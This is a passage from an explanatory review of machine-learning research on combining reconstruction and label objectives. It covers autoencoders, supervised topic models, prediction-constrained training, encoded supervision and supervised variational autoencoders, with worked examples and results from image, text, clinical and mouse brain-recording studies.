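The two objectives conflicted less when the representation had more dimensions. Trained on labels alone, the fully connected networks came close to their best accuracy with four dimensions, while reconstruction kept improving as Rathjens and Wiskott added dimensions, up to 512. Label information needs few dimensions, so a large enough representation can hold it even when the model is trained mostly on reconstruction. Beyond a certain size, models with w near 0.1 did about as well on each task as models trained for that task alone.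 At w = 0, extra dimensions closed much less of the gap in accuracy. Adding dimensions also adds weights to the neighbouring layers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of representation size from that of network size.

They varied network size separately, with the representation fixed at 16 dimensions. On MNIST, the largest network lost a little accuracy only when w was close to zero, while the smallest network's accuracy began to drop substantially at around w = 0.4. But at w = 1, the medium network reconstructed images better than the large one.

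Contrary to the general pattern, labels improved the reconstructions of some very small networks on MNIST. At w = 0 such a network produced one blurred average of all the digits, while at w = 1 it produced a different average for each digit. Rathjens and Wiskott treat this as an outlier because it occurred only in weak models on one dataset. Still, it shows that a label can be a useful summary of an input when a network can encode little else.

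Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Superposed Latent Autoencoder*, give more recent evidence that capacity limits both tasks. To save memory, they store several wide representations on top of one another and learn to separate them, rather than shrinking each one. With the same memory, this cut reconstruction error by up to 56% compared with conventional autoencoders and raised the accuracy of classifiers that used the representations by up to 16.8 points.

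Masking is another way to learn features useful for classification without labels. Rathjens and Wiskott trained vision transformers at w = 0 with 66% of the patches hidden, either to restore only the hidden patches or to rebuild the whole image. Both versions classified better than unmasked reconstruction, and the one that restored only the hidden patches was the more accurate of the two. But both were generally less accurate than an unmasked model with a label weight of 0.01, and the version that rebuilt the whole image also reconstructed worse than that model. Rathjens and Wiskott note that their classifier used only an average over the patches, and that a better design would probably have raised accuracy.

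### Do the two claims conflict?

Le and colleagues measured how well a classifier works on new data and treated reconstruction only as a way to improve it. Rathjens and Wiskott measured both classification and reconstruction, and asked what a limited representation can hold. Training to reconstruct could improve a classifier even while training to classify makes the reconstructions worse.

But the two lines of work also differ on whether reconstruction improves classification. Rathjens and Wiskott found no benefit to accuracy, including for vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Das, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Data, Unlimited Potential*, found a large benefit for the same kind of network on the same dataset, with a label weight of 0.1. The table gives their accuracies in per cent for their smallest transformer. In the staged version, they trained for 100 passes through the data on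 reconstruction and then 100 on the labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.5 | 55.1 | 65.0 |
| Staged | 88.7 | 67.5 | 74.1 |
| Joint, w = 0.1 | 91.7 | 69.6 | 72.7 |

(CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and as many images as CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images.)

The two studies used different reconstruction tasks, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Das and colleagues hid 75% of each image from the encoder and trained it to restore the missing parts, while the classifier used the whole image. Rathjens and Wiskott tested masking only at w = 0, never together with a label loss. Their CIFAR-10 transformer represented each image with 8,192 numbers (256 patches of 32 numbers each), although the image itself has only 3,072. A model with that much room can rebuild an unmasked image mostly by copying it, which teaches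 it nothing useful for classification. To restore hidden patches, it has to learn something about how the parts of an image fit together.

The evaluation may also have hidden some of the benefit. Rathjens and Wiskott kept each model's best-performing version from all its passes through the data, which already limits overfitting, and they didn't vary the number of training images.

Das and colleagues offer some evidence that reconstruction also helps optimisation. The jointly trained model's loss surface had 12% fewer directions of downward curvature than the staged model's, and the remaining ones curved less steeply. Downward curvature makes it harder for training to settle on a good solution. Joint training also kept its advantage over labels alone when they trained for longer, so it did more than speed up learning.

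Whether the two objectives help each other also depends on the kind of unsupervised objective. When Das and colleagues replaced masked reconstruction with SimCLR, a contrastive method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 55.2%, far below the accuracy from training on labels alone. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the contrastive and label losses.

Faysal, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders*, tested the regularising effect with fewer labels. They used the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave the two losses equal weight, and also trained on the model's own confident predictions for the unlabelled images. Removing the reconstruction loss while keeping everything else the same lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 64.2%, a much smaller effect than the gains Das and colleagues report.

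Competition is easiest to see when data are plentiful and space is short. Odagiu, Belis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reduced Representations for Quantum Classifiers*, compressed 67 measurements of simulated particle collisions into 16 numbers, using 1.15 million training examples. The label was whether the collision had produced a Higgs boson. They tuned an autoencoder with a classifier once for reconstruction and once for classification. Tuning for classification raised the AUC from 0.700 to 0.734 and made the reconstruction error more than eleven times larger. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random collision with a Higgs boson above a random one without.)

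Some of that lost detail was avoidable. A variant that let the encoder place the two classes in different regions, following a distribution learned during training, reached the same AUC with less than half the reconstruction error. The tuning was noisy, though, because the settings chosen for this variant's best reconstruction gave slightly worse reconstructions on the test data than those chosen for classification.

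Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a useful representation. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes a case in which linear autoencoders reconstruct the data more accurately than nonlinear ones but discard structure that a later classifier needs. The nonlinear autoencoders recover that structure, so classifiers built on them do better.

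### Giving each objective its own part of the network

If labels need little space, a network can reserve some units for them. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) does this in a predictive coding network, in which neighbouring layers predict each other's activity and the whole network settles into a state with small prediction errors. One set of connections predicts upwards from image to label, and another predicts downwards from label to image. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, 10 of the top layer's 40 units held the label during training, and the other 30 were free to represent whatever else the image contained.

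This network classified about as accurately as comparable networks trained by standard methods. Its reconstructions, which used both the label and the free units, had errors similar to those of an earlier predictive coding model that classified far less well. The reconstructions showed differences within a class, such as different styles of the digit 4, whereas a decoder given only the class would have produced one typical image per class. On CIFAR-10 the reconstructions lacked fine detail. Oliviers and colleagues attribute this to the pooling steps in the upward path, which discard exact positions.

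Rathjens and Wiskott had suspected that predictive coding networks would show the same trade-off as their own models. In a shorter version of their study, *Antagonism between Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, they allow that some untested design might combine the two kinds of information. Results from Oliviers and colleagues suggest that separate connections and reserved units come close to doing this on simple images.

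The conflict also appears in much larger image models, whose developers want one encoder both to recognise what an image shows and to provide enough detail to generate it. *WinTok* (2026) compares two existing encoders on classification accuracy and on rFID, which measures how far rebuilt images differ from real ones as a group (lower is better). SigLIP2, trained to match images with text, reaches 81.7% accuracy and an rFID of 0.82. WeTok, trained to rebuild pixels, reaches 18.3% and 0.64. The encoders differ in more than their objective, but the asymmetry resembles the one Rathjens and Wiskott found, in that SigLIP2 loses some detail while WeTok classifies very poorly.

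In *MUSE*, Yang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the weights that the two objectives share. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in which it would change the weights. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In an encoder that shared all its weights, the cosine was −0.15. Although this conflict is mild, adding a loss for matching images with captions worsened the reconstruction score from 0.79 to 1.88, while object recognition accuracy rose from 12.4% to 70.5%. If the conflict lies in the shared weights, a wider representation alone may not remove it.

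Their solution uses the two kinds of signal to train different weights inside each transformer layer. The caption loss trains the weights that determine what information each patch passes on. Another loss trains the weights that determine which patches exchange information, so that they copy the attention patterns of an existing model, DINOv3. They also stop the reconstruction loss from altering the part that learns from captions. The cosine rose to 0.04, the reconstruction score improved to 0.62 and accuracy reached 76.1%. Captions no longer made the reconstructions worse, though much of the improvement in reconstruction came from the copied attention patterns, since adding that loss without captions already gave 0.66. A version with two entirely separate streams scored about the same on a test of image understanding (73.6 against 73.4) but needed nearly twice as many weights.

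## Why can adding labels leave the discovered factors almost unchanged?

Researchers chose how much weight to give the labels in the networks of the last section. Probabilistic models can be trained without that choice, because they assign a single probability to an input and its label together, and training raises that probability. The label then counts as only one observation, while the input may contain hundreds, so the label can have so little influence that the model finds almost the same factors as it would without labels. Topic models, which find themes in collections of documents, are a clear example.

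### One label among hundreds of words

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A topic about food, for example, might give high probabilities to "sauce" and "menu". Every document mixes the same topics in its own proportions. To produce each word, the model draws a topic from those proportions and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means searching for the topics and proportions that make the observed words most probable. A document's proportions are its representation, and the number of topics sets the representation's capacity.

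Topics that describe the words well may not help with a particular prediction. *Supervised Topic Models* (Blei and McAuliffe, 2010) gives the example of predicting a film's rating from a review. Useful topics would separate "excellent" from "terrible", but LDA may sort the reviews by genre if that is the main difference in their words. The paper's supervised LDA generates a label for each document as well as its words, using a regression on the share of words that came from each topic. Training maximises the joint probability of the words and the label. A new document has no label, so the model infers its topics from the words alone.

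Once a document's topics are fixed, the loss is a sum with one term for each word and one for the label. Each term is minus the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. A word with a probability of 1 in 150 adds about 5 nats, so 100 such words add about 500. A yes/no label adds 0.69 nats if the model gives both answers equal probability, which is 0.14% of the total. Predicting the label perfectly would remove those 0.69 nats, but changing the topics so that the average word's term fell by 0.007 nats would reduce the loss by about the same amount.

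If the model is correct, leaving the factors almost unchanged does no harm, because the factors that explain the inputs are also the right ones for predicting the label. But *Generative Principal Component Regression via Variational Inference* (2024) explains that when the model is even slightly misspecified, such as by having one dimension too few, maximum likelihood favors fitting the inputs over predicting the label, because the inputs have much more total variation. As in the earlier one-factor example, prediction worsens most when the label depends on the smaller variations.

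Hughes, Elibol and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Supervised topic models for clinical interpretability*, using artificial documents whose "words" were the 144 pixels of a small square image. Six topics, each a horizontal or vertical bar, produced the words, while the labels depended on combinations of bars, so the best topics for the words were not the best ones for the labels. The researchers fitted six topics without labels (w = 0) and with labels at equal weight (w = 0.5), and the two sets of topics were practically identical.

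Blei and McAuliffe's supervised LDA predicted film ratings and the political slant of amendments in two sessions of the US Senate better than a regression on ordinary LDA topics. On the amendments, it explained 27% and 23% of the variation in held-out data, compared with 15% and 16% for the lasso, a regression on the words that drops unhelpful ones. The labels may have helped partly because they were continuous numbers. The model estimates the variance of its prediction error and divides the squared error by it, so a small estimate acts like a large label multiplier. This mechanism isn't available for yes/no labels.

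### Why repeating the label can fail

A common remedy is to count each label r times, which multiplies the label's term in the loss by r. Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) show in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* that this can still produce poor predictions. During training, the model infers each input's factors from the input and its label together, but for a new input it has no label to use.

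The algebra makes the fault visible. Let x be an input, y its label and h the cluster it belongs to. With r copies of the label, training maximises

log p(x) + log Σ p(h | x) p(y | h)^r

where the sum runs over the clusters. Predicting y from x alone would call for

log p(x) + r · log Σ p(h | x) p(y | h)

In the replicated version, the power r is inside the sum. Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to a cluster whose labels are all positive or to one whose labels are all negative, so the model can only guess its label. Under replication the loss is 0.69 nats however many copies of the label there are, because one copy is enough to identify the cluster. With the power outside the sum, the loss is 0.69r nats.

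Hughes and colleagues give an example with six inputs, the numbers 1 to 6, of which 2, 4 and 5 have positive labels. The model has two bell-shaped clusters. With many copies of each label, the best solution puts the positive inputs in one cluster and the negative ones in the other. The clusters have centres at 3.7 and 3.3 and overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell from the input alone which cluster it came from. An alternative model has a narrow cluster around 4.5 with only positive labels. Its other cluster is wide, centred on 2, and covers the remaining inputs, producing a positive label a quarter of the time. The table shows the probability each model gives to the correct label when given only the input.

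| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | − | + | − | + | + | − | |
| Clusters sorted by label | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | −3.51 |
| Narrow and wide clusters | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 | −2.66 |

Guessing would score −4.16. The label-sorted model misclassifies 2 and 3, while the alternative misclassifies only 2. Adding the input loss gives the total losses below, where lower is better.

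| Training objective | Clusters sorted by label | Narrow and wide clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood, one label each | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| Ten copies of each label | 15.5 | 40.2 |
| Label prediction from x alone, times ten | 47.1 | 43.7 |

Extra copies of the label add almost nothing to the label-sorted model's loss, because each of its clusters predicts one label with near certainty. They add much more to the loss of the better predictor, whose wide cluster contains both labels. If we instead multiply the loss for predicting y from x, the better predictor has the lower total loss once the multiplier exceeds about 6 (w = 0.86).

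Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation of 350 points. Replication with 4, 16 or 64 copies left the error rate at about 0.4 each time. Multiplying the loss for predicting y from x by 4 (w = 0.8) lowered the error rate to about 0.25, which is close to the best possible because half of the points came from a region with an even, random mix of labels.

Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Autoencoders Learn Robust Joint Factor Models of Neural Activity*, call the same fault *factor dragging*, because the label drags the factors towards values that explain it. Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating a brain network predictive of stress and genotype with supervised autoencoders*, measure it as the average difference between the factors estimated with and without the label. They simulated 20 inputs and one outcome from three factors, the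 largest of them unrelated to the outcome, and fitted a model with only two factors. As they raised the label weight, the error in predicting the outcome fell to zero when the model used the outcome to estimate the factors. When it used only the inputs, predictions improved slightly and then got worse.

Repeating the label does work in some cases. In *Improved Bayesian Logistic Supervised Topic Models with Data Augmentation*, Zhu, Zheng and Zhang (2013) put a multiplier on the label inside the joint model, which is equivalent to repeating it. They classified posts from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on religion. With a multiplier of 1, the joint model had low accuracy even on the training posts, and LDA followed by a separate classifier did better. With a multiplier of 25 (w = 0.96), the joint model was more accurate than LDA with a separate classifier, and multipliers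 from 9 to 100 worked about equally well.

The formula above suggests that labels change the factors little when the input already settles which cluster it belongs to. The sum then has only one term that matters, so it makes no difference whether the power is inside or outside the sum. A post with many telltale words probably comes close to this. Replication is risky when the input leaves the factors uncertain, which is also when the label can change them most.

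### Putting the weight on the prediction

Hughes and colleagues propose *prediction-constrained training*, which looks for the best model of the inputs among those that predict the labels well enough. In practice they minimise

−Σ log p(x) − λ Σ log p(y | x)

where each value of the label multiplier λ corresponds to some required level of accuracy. Because log p(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(x, y), a multiplier of 1 gives back the ordinary joint likelihood. Replication with one copy gives the same thing. The methods differ only when the label gets more weight than that.

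For a topic model, p(y | x) is an average over every possible mix of topics, which takes too much computation to be practical. Hughes and colleagues instead use the single most probable mix given the words, found in about 100 small steps, and train the topics by tracing the label error back through those steps. The label plays no part in choosing a document's mix, so training can improve predictions only by changing the topics or the regression that predicts the label from the mix.

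Inferring topics from the words alone doesn't correct this problem unless the labels also get a larger weight. Hughes and colleagues inferred topics this way in a 2016 paper that used the records of 49,322 patients with depression to predict which of 16 antidepressants would work. Adding labels at equal weight left the average AUC at 0.65 and changed the AUC for any one drug by no more than 0.03.

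The 2017 experiments used much larger multipliers, 1,000 for restaurants (w = 0.999) and 100 for patients (w = 0.99). Hughes and colleagues joined all the Yelp reviews of a restaurant into one document and predicted seven attributes, such as whether it delivers or has a patio. They also predicted which of ten antidepressants would suit each of 64,431 patients, treating the codes for earlier diagnoses, tests and medicines as words. The table gives the average AUC on held-out data.

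| Method | Restaurants | Antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, then a regression | 0.867 | 0.599 |
| Prediction-constrained topics | 0.879 | 0.635 |
| Topics trained on labels only (w = 1) | 0.885 | 0.630 |
| Logistic regression on all words or codes | 0.896 | 0.592 |

These large weights help compensate for the average restaurant having about 1,870 words and only seven labels. At 5 nats per word, the words contribute about 9,300 nats to the loss. Guessing all seven labels contributes 4.9 nats, which the multiplier raises to 4,900. Hughes and colleagues suggest a multiplier of roughly the number of words in an average document, and a much larger one when few documents have labels.

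The topics changed as well as the scores. In one test, the documents were artificial images made from 26 letters and four background patterns, and the label recorded whether an image contained a vowel. A model with ten topics could not represent every letter, and without labels it used its topics mainly on consonants, which outnumber vowels. A multiplier of 10 changed little, but with a multiplier of 100 the topics looked like letters and separated E from F and I from J, pairs that share many pixels.

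In the patient data, the strongest predictor of success with the drug bupropion was a topic made up of migraine diagnoses and medicines, and the strongest predictor of failure was a topic about male fertility tests. When Hughes and colleagues trained on labels only, the corresponding topics were incoherent. One combined another antidepressant with an abnormal test finding and an ovarian-region cyst. A clinician who worked with them agreed that these topics made little sense. Coherent topics are easier to investigate, but they don't show that migraine affects how well the drug works. "Success" meant staying on the same drugs for at least 90 days, which also depends on doctors' prescribing habits.

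The method is hard to train. Starting from the unsupervised topics didn't help Hughes and colleagues, because training often stayed close to those topics. They needed many random starts, and on the restaurant reviews even the best run with 100 topics and a multiplier of 100 ended in a poor solution. *On Learning Prediction-Focused Mixtures* (2021) also describes prediction-constrained models as difficult to optimise. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) applies the same objective to variational autoencoders, whose encoder computes the factors from the input in one pass instead of many steps.

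Chiu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Learning Approach for Semi-supervised Neural Topic Modeling*, reverse the order in which the model produces words and labels, so that it draws the label first. Their model keeps a separate set of topics for each label, so a sports article and a business article always use different topics. A classifier supplies the label when it is missing, and a multiplier on the classifier's loss sets the balance. The label therefore shapes the topics even when it is irrelevant. To test the effect of an irrelevant label, they made artificial documents whose label recorded only whether the number of words was even. The model needed more topics to compensate, and adding topics improved it more than it did with informative labels.

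### Letting labels act only through the input

Talbot and colleagues reach a similar solution for factor models, in which each input is a weighted sum of a few factors. Ordinary joint training freely adjusts the factor values for each training example to fit both the input and the label. In *encoded supervision*, their alternative, an encoder has to compute the factor values from the input. The label affects training only by changing the encoder, the factors and the prediction head. The same encoder computes the factor values for new inputs, so there is no dragging, although a learned encoder can introduce its own bias.

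For linear models with squared errors, the difference between the two methods is a single term. In the earlier notation, where Ŷ holds a regression's predictions of the labels Y from the inputs X, the best factors are the top eigenvectors of

- (1 − w) XXᵀ + w YYᵀ for ordinary joint training
- (1 − w) XXᵀ + w ŶŶᵀ for encoded supervision

In this case, encoded supervision is the same as principal covariates regression. The joint version uses the labels themselves, including the part that no linear function of the inputs can predict. At a high label weight, a factor can copy the label, which makes the training error vanish but is useless for a new input.

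Talbot and colleagues developed the method to find networks of brain regions that a treatment might target. They used recordings of electrical activity in 11 brain regions of 26 mice, 12 of which carried a mutation used to model bipolar disorder. Each mouse spent time in its home cage, in an open field and hanging by its tail, which is highly stressful. They cut the recordings into one-second windows and described each window with 3,696 numbers: the strength of activity in each region, and the synchrony between each pair of regions, at 56 frequencies. The label was either the mouse's genotype or whether it was outside its home cage, which they counted as stress.

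The strongest patterns in brain recordings often come from movement or other activity unrelated to the label, and any practical model has far fewer factors than the brain has networks. One study fitted five factors to recordings from 18 mice and tested them on the other eight.

| Training | Genotype: AUC | Genotype: reconstruction error | Stress: AUC | Stress: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
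| Inputs first, then labels | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Joint, factors from input and label | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Encoded supervision | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The stress result is more convincing than the genotype result because every mouse supplied windows from both stress conditions. Each mouse has only one genotype, so the genotype AUC of 0.66 depends on differences between only eight animals. Reconstruction error rose by more than a third for genotype and by a third for stress, though Talbot and colleagues call the loss small. They used a single label weight because tuning it took too much computation, and they expected a fully tuned joint model to at least match the staged one.

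A second model, with 25 factors and only one allowed to predict the label, gave a similar gap for stress (0.94, compared with 0.54 for staged training and 0.53 for joint training). It also fitted the recordings better than the model trained without labels. Labels can't improve the best possible fit to the training inputs, so the comparison models may not have reached their best solutions.

Staged training does as well as encoded supervision when the label follows one of the largest factors. Talbot and colleagues showed this with clothing images that they generated from 40 components and then modeled with five. For telling T-shirts from shirts, staged training reached an AUC of 0.90 and encoded supervision 0.89. For telling T-shirts from coats, staged training reached 0.76 and encoded supervision 0.89. Joint training did worse than both methods on each task. Researchers seldom know in advance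 whether the label follows a large factor.

The stress network they identified also pointed to a target for brain stimulation. According to Talbot and colleagues, the study that supplied the recordings had already changed animals' behaviour by stimulating that target. That change in behaviour is better evidence than prediction alone that the factor is biologically meaningful.

### Is this just discriminative training?

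Like an ordinary classifier, discriminative training fits only p(y | x) and ignores how probable the inputs are. Prediction-constrained training and encoded supervision both predict the label from the input and need large label weights, so one could see them as classifiers with a narrow middle layer, which is what they are at w = 1. Some supervised topic models had already moved towards discriminative training. DiscLDA maximises the conditional probability of the labels, and *MedLDA* (2009) argues for training a wide margin between classes because that is closer still to the final task.

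The results at high weights below 1 show that the input loss still matters. On the restaurant reviews, the prediction-constrained topics were only 0.006 worse at predicting labels than the topics trained on labels alone. But with 100 topics, the label-only model's held-out loss was more than 0.4 nats per word higher, or about 750 nats for an average restaurant. Many sets of topics predict the labels almost equally well, and the input loss selects one that also describes the documents. It also lets the model learn from documents without labels, which a purely discriminative loss can't use.

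The objection is harder to answer if prediction is the only goal. Logistic regression on all the words beat every topic model on the restaurant data. In the 2016 antidepressant study, a regression on all the codes matched or beat the topic models for nearly every drug. The constrained topics beat that kind of regression in the 2017 study, where labels were rare for some drugs and every method predicted weakly, so reducing the inputs to a few topics may have limited overfitting. On the restaurant data, a researcher who wants the factors themselves would give up 0.017 of AUC compared with the regression, which finds no topics.

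## Do factors shaped by labels still describe the data?

With encoded supervision, a model computes factors for new cases just as it does in training. But scientists usually interpret the model's decoder, because it shows which measurements rise or fall with each factor. Training on a label can move the encoder so far that its factor values no longer match the ones the decoder implies, so the factors that predict the label are not quite the same as the ones scientists interpret.

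### How a label pulls the encoder away

In a variational autoencoder, the decoder p(x | z) and the reference distribution p(z) together determine the *posterior* p(z | x), which describes how probable each set of factor values z is for a given input x. The posterior is usually too hard to compute, so a network called the encoder, q(z | x), approximates it, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains. Without labels, training moves the encoder as close to the decoder's posterior as the encoder's form allows.

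A *supervised variational autoencoder* adds a label term to the quantity that training maximises:

E[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + λ E[log p(y | z)]

Here E is the average over factor values drawn from the encoder, and λ is a label multiplier. Tu, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Supervising the Decoder of Variational Autoencoders to Improve Scientific Utility*, examined the point where training settles and no small change to the weights improves the total. For the encoder's weights, φ, that point satisfies

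∇φ E[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] = −λ ∇φ E[log p(y | z)]

The gradient ∇φ gives the direction in which changing φ raises a quantity fastest. The left side is the gradient from the inputs, and the right side is the gradient from the label with its sign reversed. At λ = 0 the right side is zero, and the encoder is at its best approximation to the posterior. When the label is included, the two gradients cancel at a different encoder setting, unless changing the encoder would not improve the prediction.

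The decoder's weights don't appear in the label term. The decoder learns to rebuild the inputs from the factor values the encoder supplies, so it adapts to the label only as far as that helps reconstruction.

A two-input example shows how the encoder and decoder can imply different factors. Let x₁ have variance 4 and x₂ variance 1, as before, but with a covariance of 1. The label is x₂, and the model has one factor. At a very high label weight, the encoder outputs z = x₂. The best decoder then sets both x₁ and x₂ equal to z, because x₁ rises by one unit on average when x₂ does. If the model assumes equal noise in both inputs, the decoder's posterior estimate of the factor is proportional to x₁ + x₂, even though the encoder uses only x₂. That estimate explains only 57% of the variation in the label, while the encoder's output explains all of it.

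### Why reconstruction error misses the problem

Reconstruction error measures the encoder and decoder as a pair, so it is low whenever the decoder can undo what the encoder did, even if the decoder would have assigned different factor values. Tu and colleagues found that a supervised variational autoencoder reconstructed handwritten digits reasonably well and classified them accurately. Image quality fell at very high label weights, but that doesn't establish a mismatch between encoder and decoder, because quality can also fall when the label uses up capacity.

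The mismatch matters when someone uses the decoder to decide what to change. Neuroscientists, for example, look for the brain regions most strongly tied to a predictive factor and then stimulate them. In the two-input example, x₁ and x₂ seem equally good targets based on the decoder, but if the label depends on x₂ alone, changing x₁ has no effect on the label.

*Generative Principal Component Regression via Variational Inference* contains a larger simulation of the same kind. The data had 440 inputs and ten overlapping factors, and the label depended on the weakest factor, which affected only the first 40 inputs. The fitted models had five factors. The supervised variational autoencoder's encoder predicted the label almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), but the posterior computed from its decoder reached an AUC of only 0.83, not far above the 0.77 from PCA followed by a regression.

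The researchers then simulated 100 interventions for each model. In each one, they chose ten inputs at random from the 50 with the largest decoder weights and raised each by one unit. The score behind the label rose by 0.41 on average with targets from the supervised variational autoencoder and by 0.18 with targets from PCA. They had chosen overlapping factors because overlap lets the encoder and decoder diverge, and they assumed that the inputs cause the outcome. The simulation therefore shows that the damage can be large, but not how large it usually is.

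### The refit test

To check directly whether the factors still describe the data, Tu and colleagues freeze the decoder and classifier and train a new encoder on the input loss alone, so that it approximates the posterior the decoder implies. They then measure the KL divergence, in nats, between the original encoder's distribution and the new one's, which is zero if the two agree. They call this measure "scientific utility", although a larger value means a less useful decoder. They also test how well the frozen classifier predicts labels from the new encoder's factor values.

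On the digits, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 16.0% (guessing would give 10%), but the new encoder still reconstructed the images reasonably well. Almost all of the classifier's success depended on the shift in the encoder.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the classifier learned from the old factor values. It can fail on the new ones because they lie in different positions, even if they still separate the digits. That probably happened here, at least in part. In plots, the refitted factors looked much like those of an unsupervised model, and a new classifier trained on an unsupervised model's factors reached 89.3%. The test therefore shows that the encoder, decoder and classifier don't form one consistent model, which a scientist designing an experiment needs to know, but it doesn't show that the decoder has lost all information about the label.

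The refitted encoder also only approximates the true posterior. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the posterior may have a shape the encoder's distribution can't take, and that any network has limited flexibility. Both encoders share these limits, so the divergence between them still mostly reflects the label.

Linear models avoid this complication because a formula gives their posterior exactly. *Generative Principal Component Regression* applies it to two sets of mouse recordings, allowing only one factor in each model to predict the label. For stress, the encoder's and decoder's values for that factor had a correlation of 0.88, and the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.83 when the decoder's values replaced the encoder's. For the factors with no link to the label, the correlation was 1.0. When the task was to tell whether a mouse was near another mouse or near an object, the correlation for the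 predictive factor was only 0.39. The decoder's version of that factor predicted no better than chance (0.51), so a diagram of it would look like a social brain network but give no information about social behaviour.

### Letting the label change the decoder

The remedy that Tu and colleagues propose is *second-order supervision*. It requires the encoder to be the best approximation to the decoder's posterior, as in an unsupervised model, and lets the label change the decoder instead. Each round of training has four steps:

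1. Adjust the decoder to fit the inputs better.
2. Adjust the encoder to fit the inputs better.
3. Adjust the classifier to predict the label better.
4. Adjust the decoder again, in the direction that would have made step 2 produce an encoder with better predictions.

The last step needs the derivative of an update that is itself based on derivatives, which gives the method its name. At the end of training, the decoder's condition depends on the labels, but the encoder's condition is the same as it would be without them. Refitting the encoder should therefore change little. The argument that training converges relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that deep networks don't strictly meet, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

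Forcing the encoder to match the posterior can reduce accuracy, so an intermediate version uses two encoders. One approximates the posterior, while the other makes the predictions and is penalized for diverging from the first. A strong penalty gives nearly the same result as second-order supervision, while a weak one leaves the predictive encoder almost unconstrained.

They tested these methods with two kinds of decoder. One was a small neural network. The other was additive, meaning that it built each input as a sum of non-negative contributions from the factors, which lets a scientist read each factor as a network of brain regions. All the models had 20 factors. Besides the digits, the data were:

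- **Human brain recordings** from 15 people watching film clips with negative, neutral or positive content. Each one-second window had 950 measurements, and the label was the type of clip.
- **Mouse brain recordings** from the same 26 animals as the stress study in the last section, now with three levels of stress as the label.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the neural network decoder and then for the additive one. Guessing gives about 33% on both sets of recordings. The last column is the divergence from the refit test on the mouse data.

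| Training | Digits | Human recordings | Mouse recordings | Divergence, mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs first, then labels | 89.3 / 63.5 | 46.6 / 35.6 | 58.3 / 54.8 | – |
| Supervised variational autoencoder | 97.7 / 97.1 | 61.1 / 60.2 | 88.8 / 88.7 | 415 / 196 |
| The same, with encoder refitted | 16.0 / 65.7 | 35.9 / 35.3 | 35.7 / 44.5 | – |
| Second-order supervision | 93.1 / 65.2 | 52.6 / 37.1 | 73.8 / 69.4 | 1.8 / 23 |
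| Two encoders | 98.3 / 97.8 | 60.4 / 60.0 | 88.5 / 88.6 | 105 / 141 |

On the mouse data, second-order supervision nearly removed the divergence and was about 15 points more accurate than staged training with either decoder. But it was about 15 to 19 points less accurate than the biased model, so much of that model's accuracy came from factor values that its decoder didn't support.

Results are mixed for the additive decoder, the one scientists would want to interpret. On the digits and the human recordings, second-order supervision beat staged training by less than two points. Tu and colleagues expected some loss, because such a simple decoder can describe only certain kinds of factor. If no factor of that kind both describes the inputs and predicts the label, moving the label's influence to the decoder can't create one.

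The two-encoder version recovered nearly all of the accuracy, but on the mouse data it also brought back much of the divergence. With the additive decoder, the divergence was 141 nats, compared with 196 for the biased model. These figures are unstable because the spread across test groups was almost as large as the averages. A version of the two-encoder method without step 4 was just as accurate on the mice, with a divergence of 56 for the neural network decoder and 155 for the additive one. So there is no clear sign that changing the decoder helped at these settings. Tu and colleagues argue from the whole range of penalties, where the full method was more accurate at the same divergence.

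When the model is linear, *Generative Principal Component Regression* offers a simpler solution. It replaces the encoder with the exact posterior, so the label can act only through the decoder. In the simulation, this gave an AUC of 0.96, and the intervention targets raised the score by 0.89, more than twice as much as those from the supervised variational autoencoder. On the mouse recordings, the AUC was 0.91 for stress and 0.57 for social behaviour, compared with 0.94 and 0.57 for the best ordinary regressions, so removing the mismatch reduced accuracy only slightly here. The researchers did not test the targets in live animals because a second stimulation experiment would have been too slow and expensive.

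### Rotating factors towards a label

Sometimes a researcher can line factors up with a label without changing how well the model fits the data. As in principal covariates regression, a linear decoder can undo any mixing of the factors. If W holds the weight of each factor on each input and T is any invertible matrix, then

Wz = (WT⁻¹)(Tz)

If T is a rotation, even the probabilities stay the same, because a standard bell curve looks the same from every direction. The inputs therefore can't determine which axes are right. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves a related result for models of yes/no data, where a large number of inputs determines the decoder, but only up to a rotation. A researcher can pick the rotation whose axes best match the labels, because rotating the encoder and decoder together introduces no mismatch between them.

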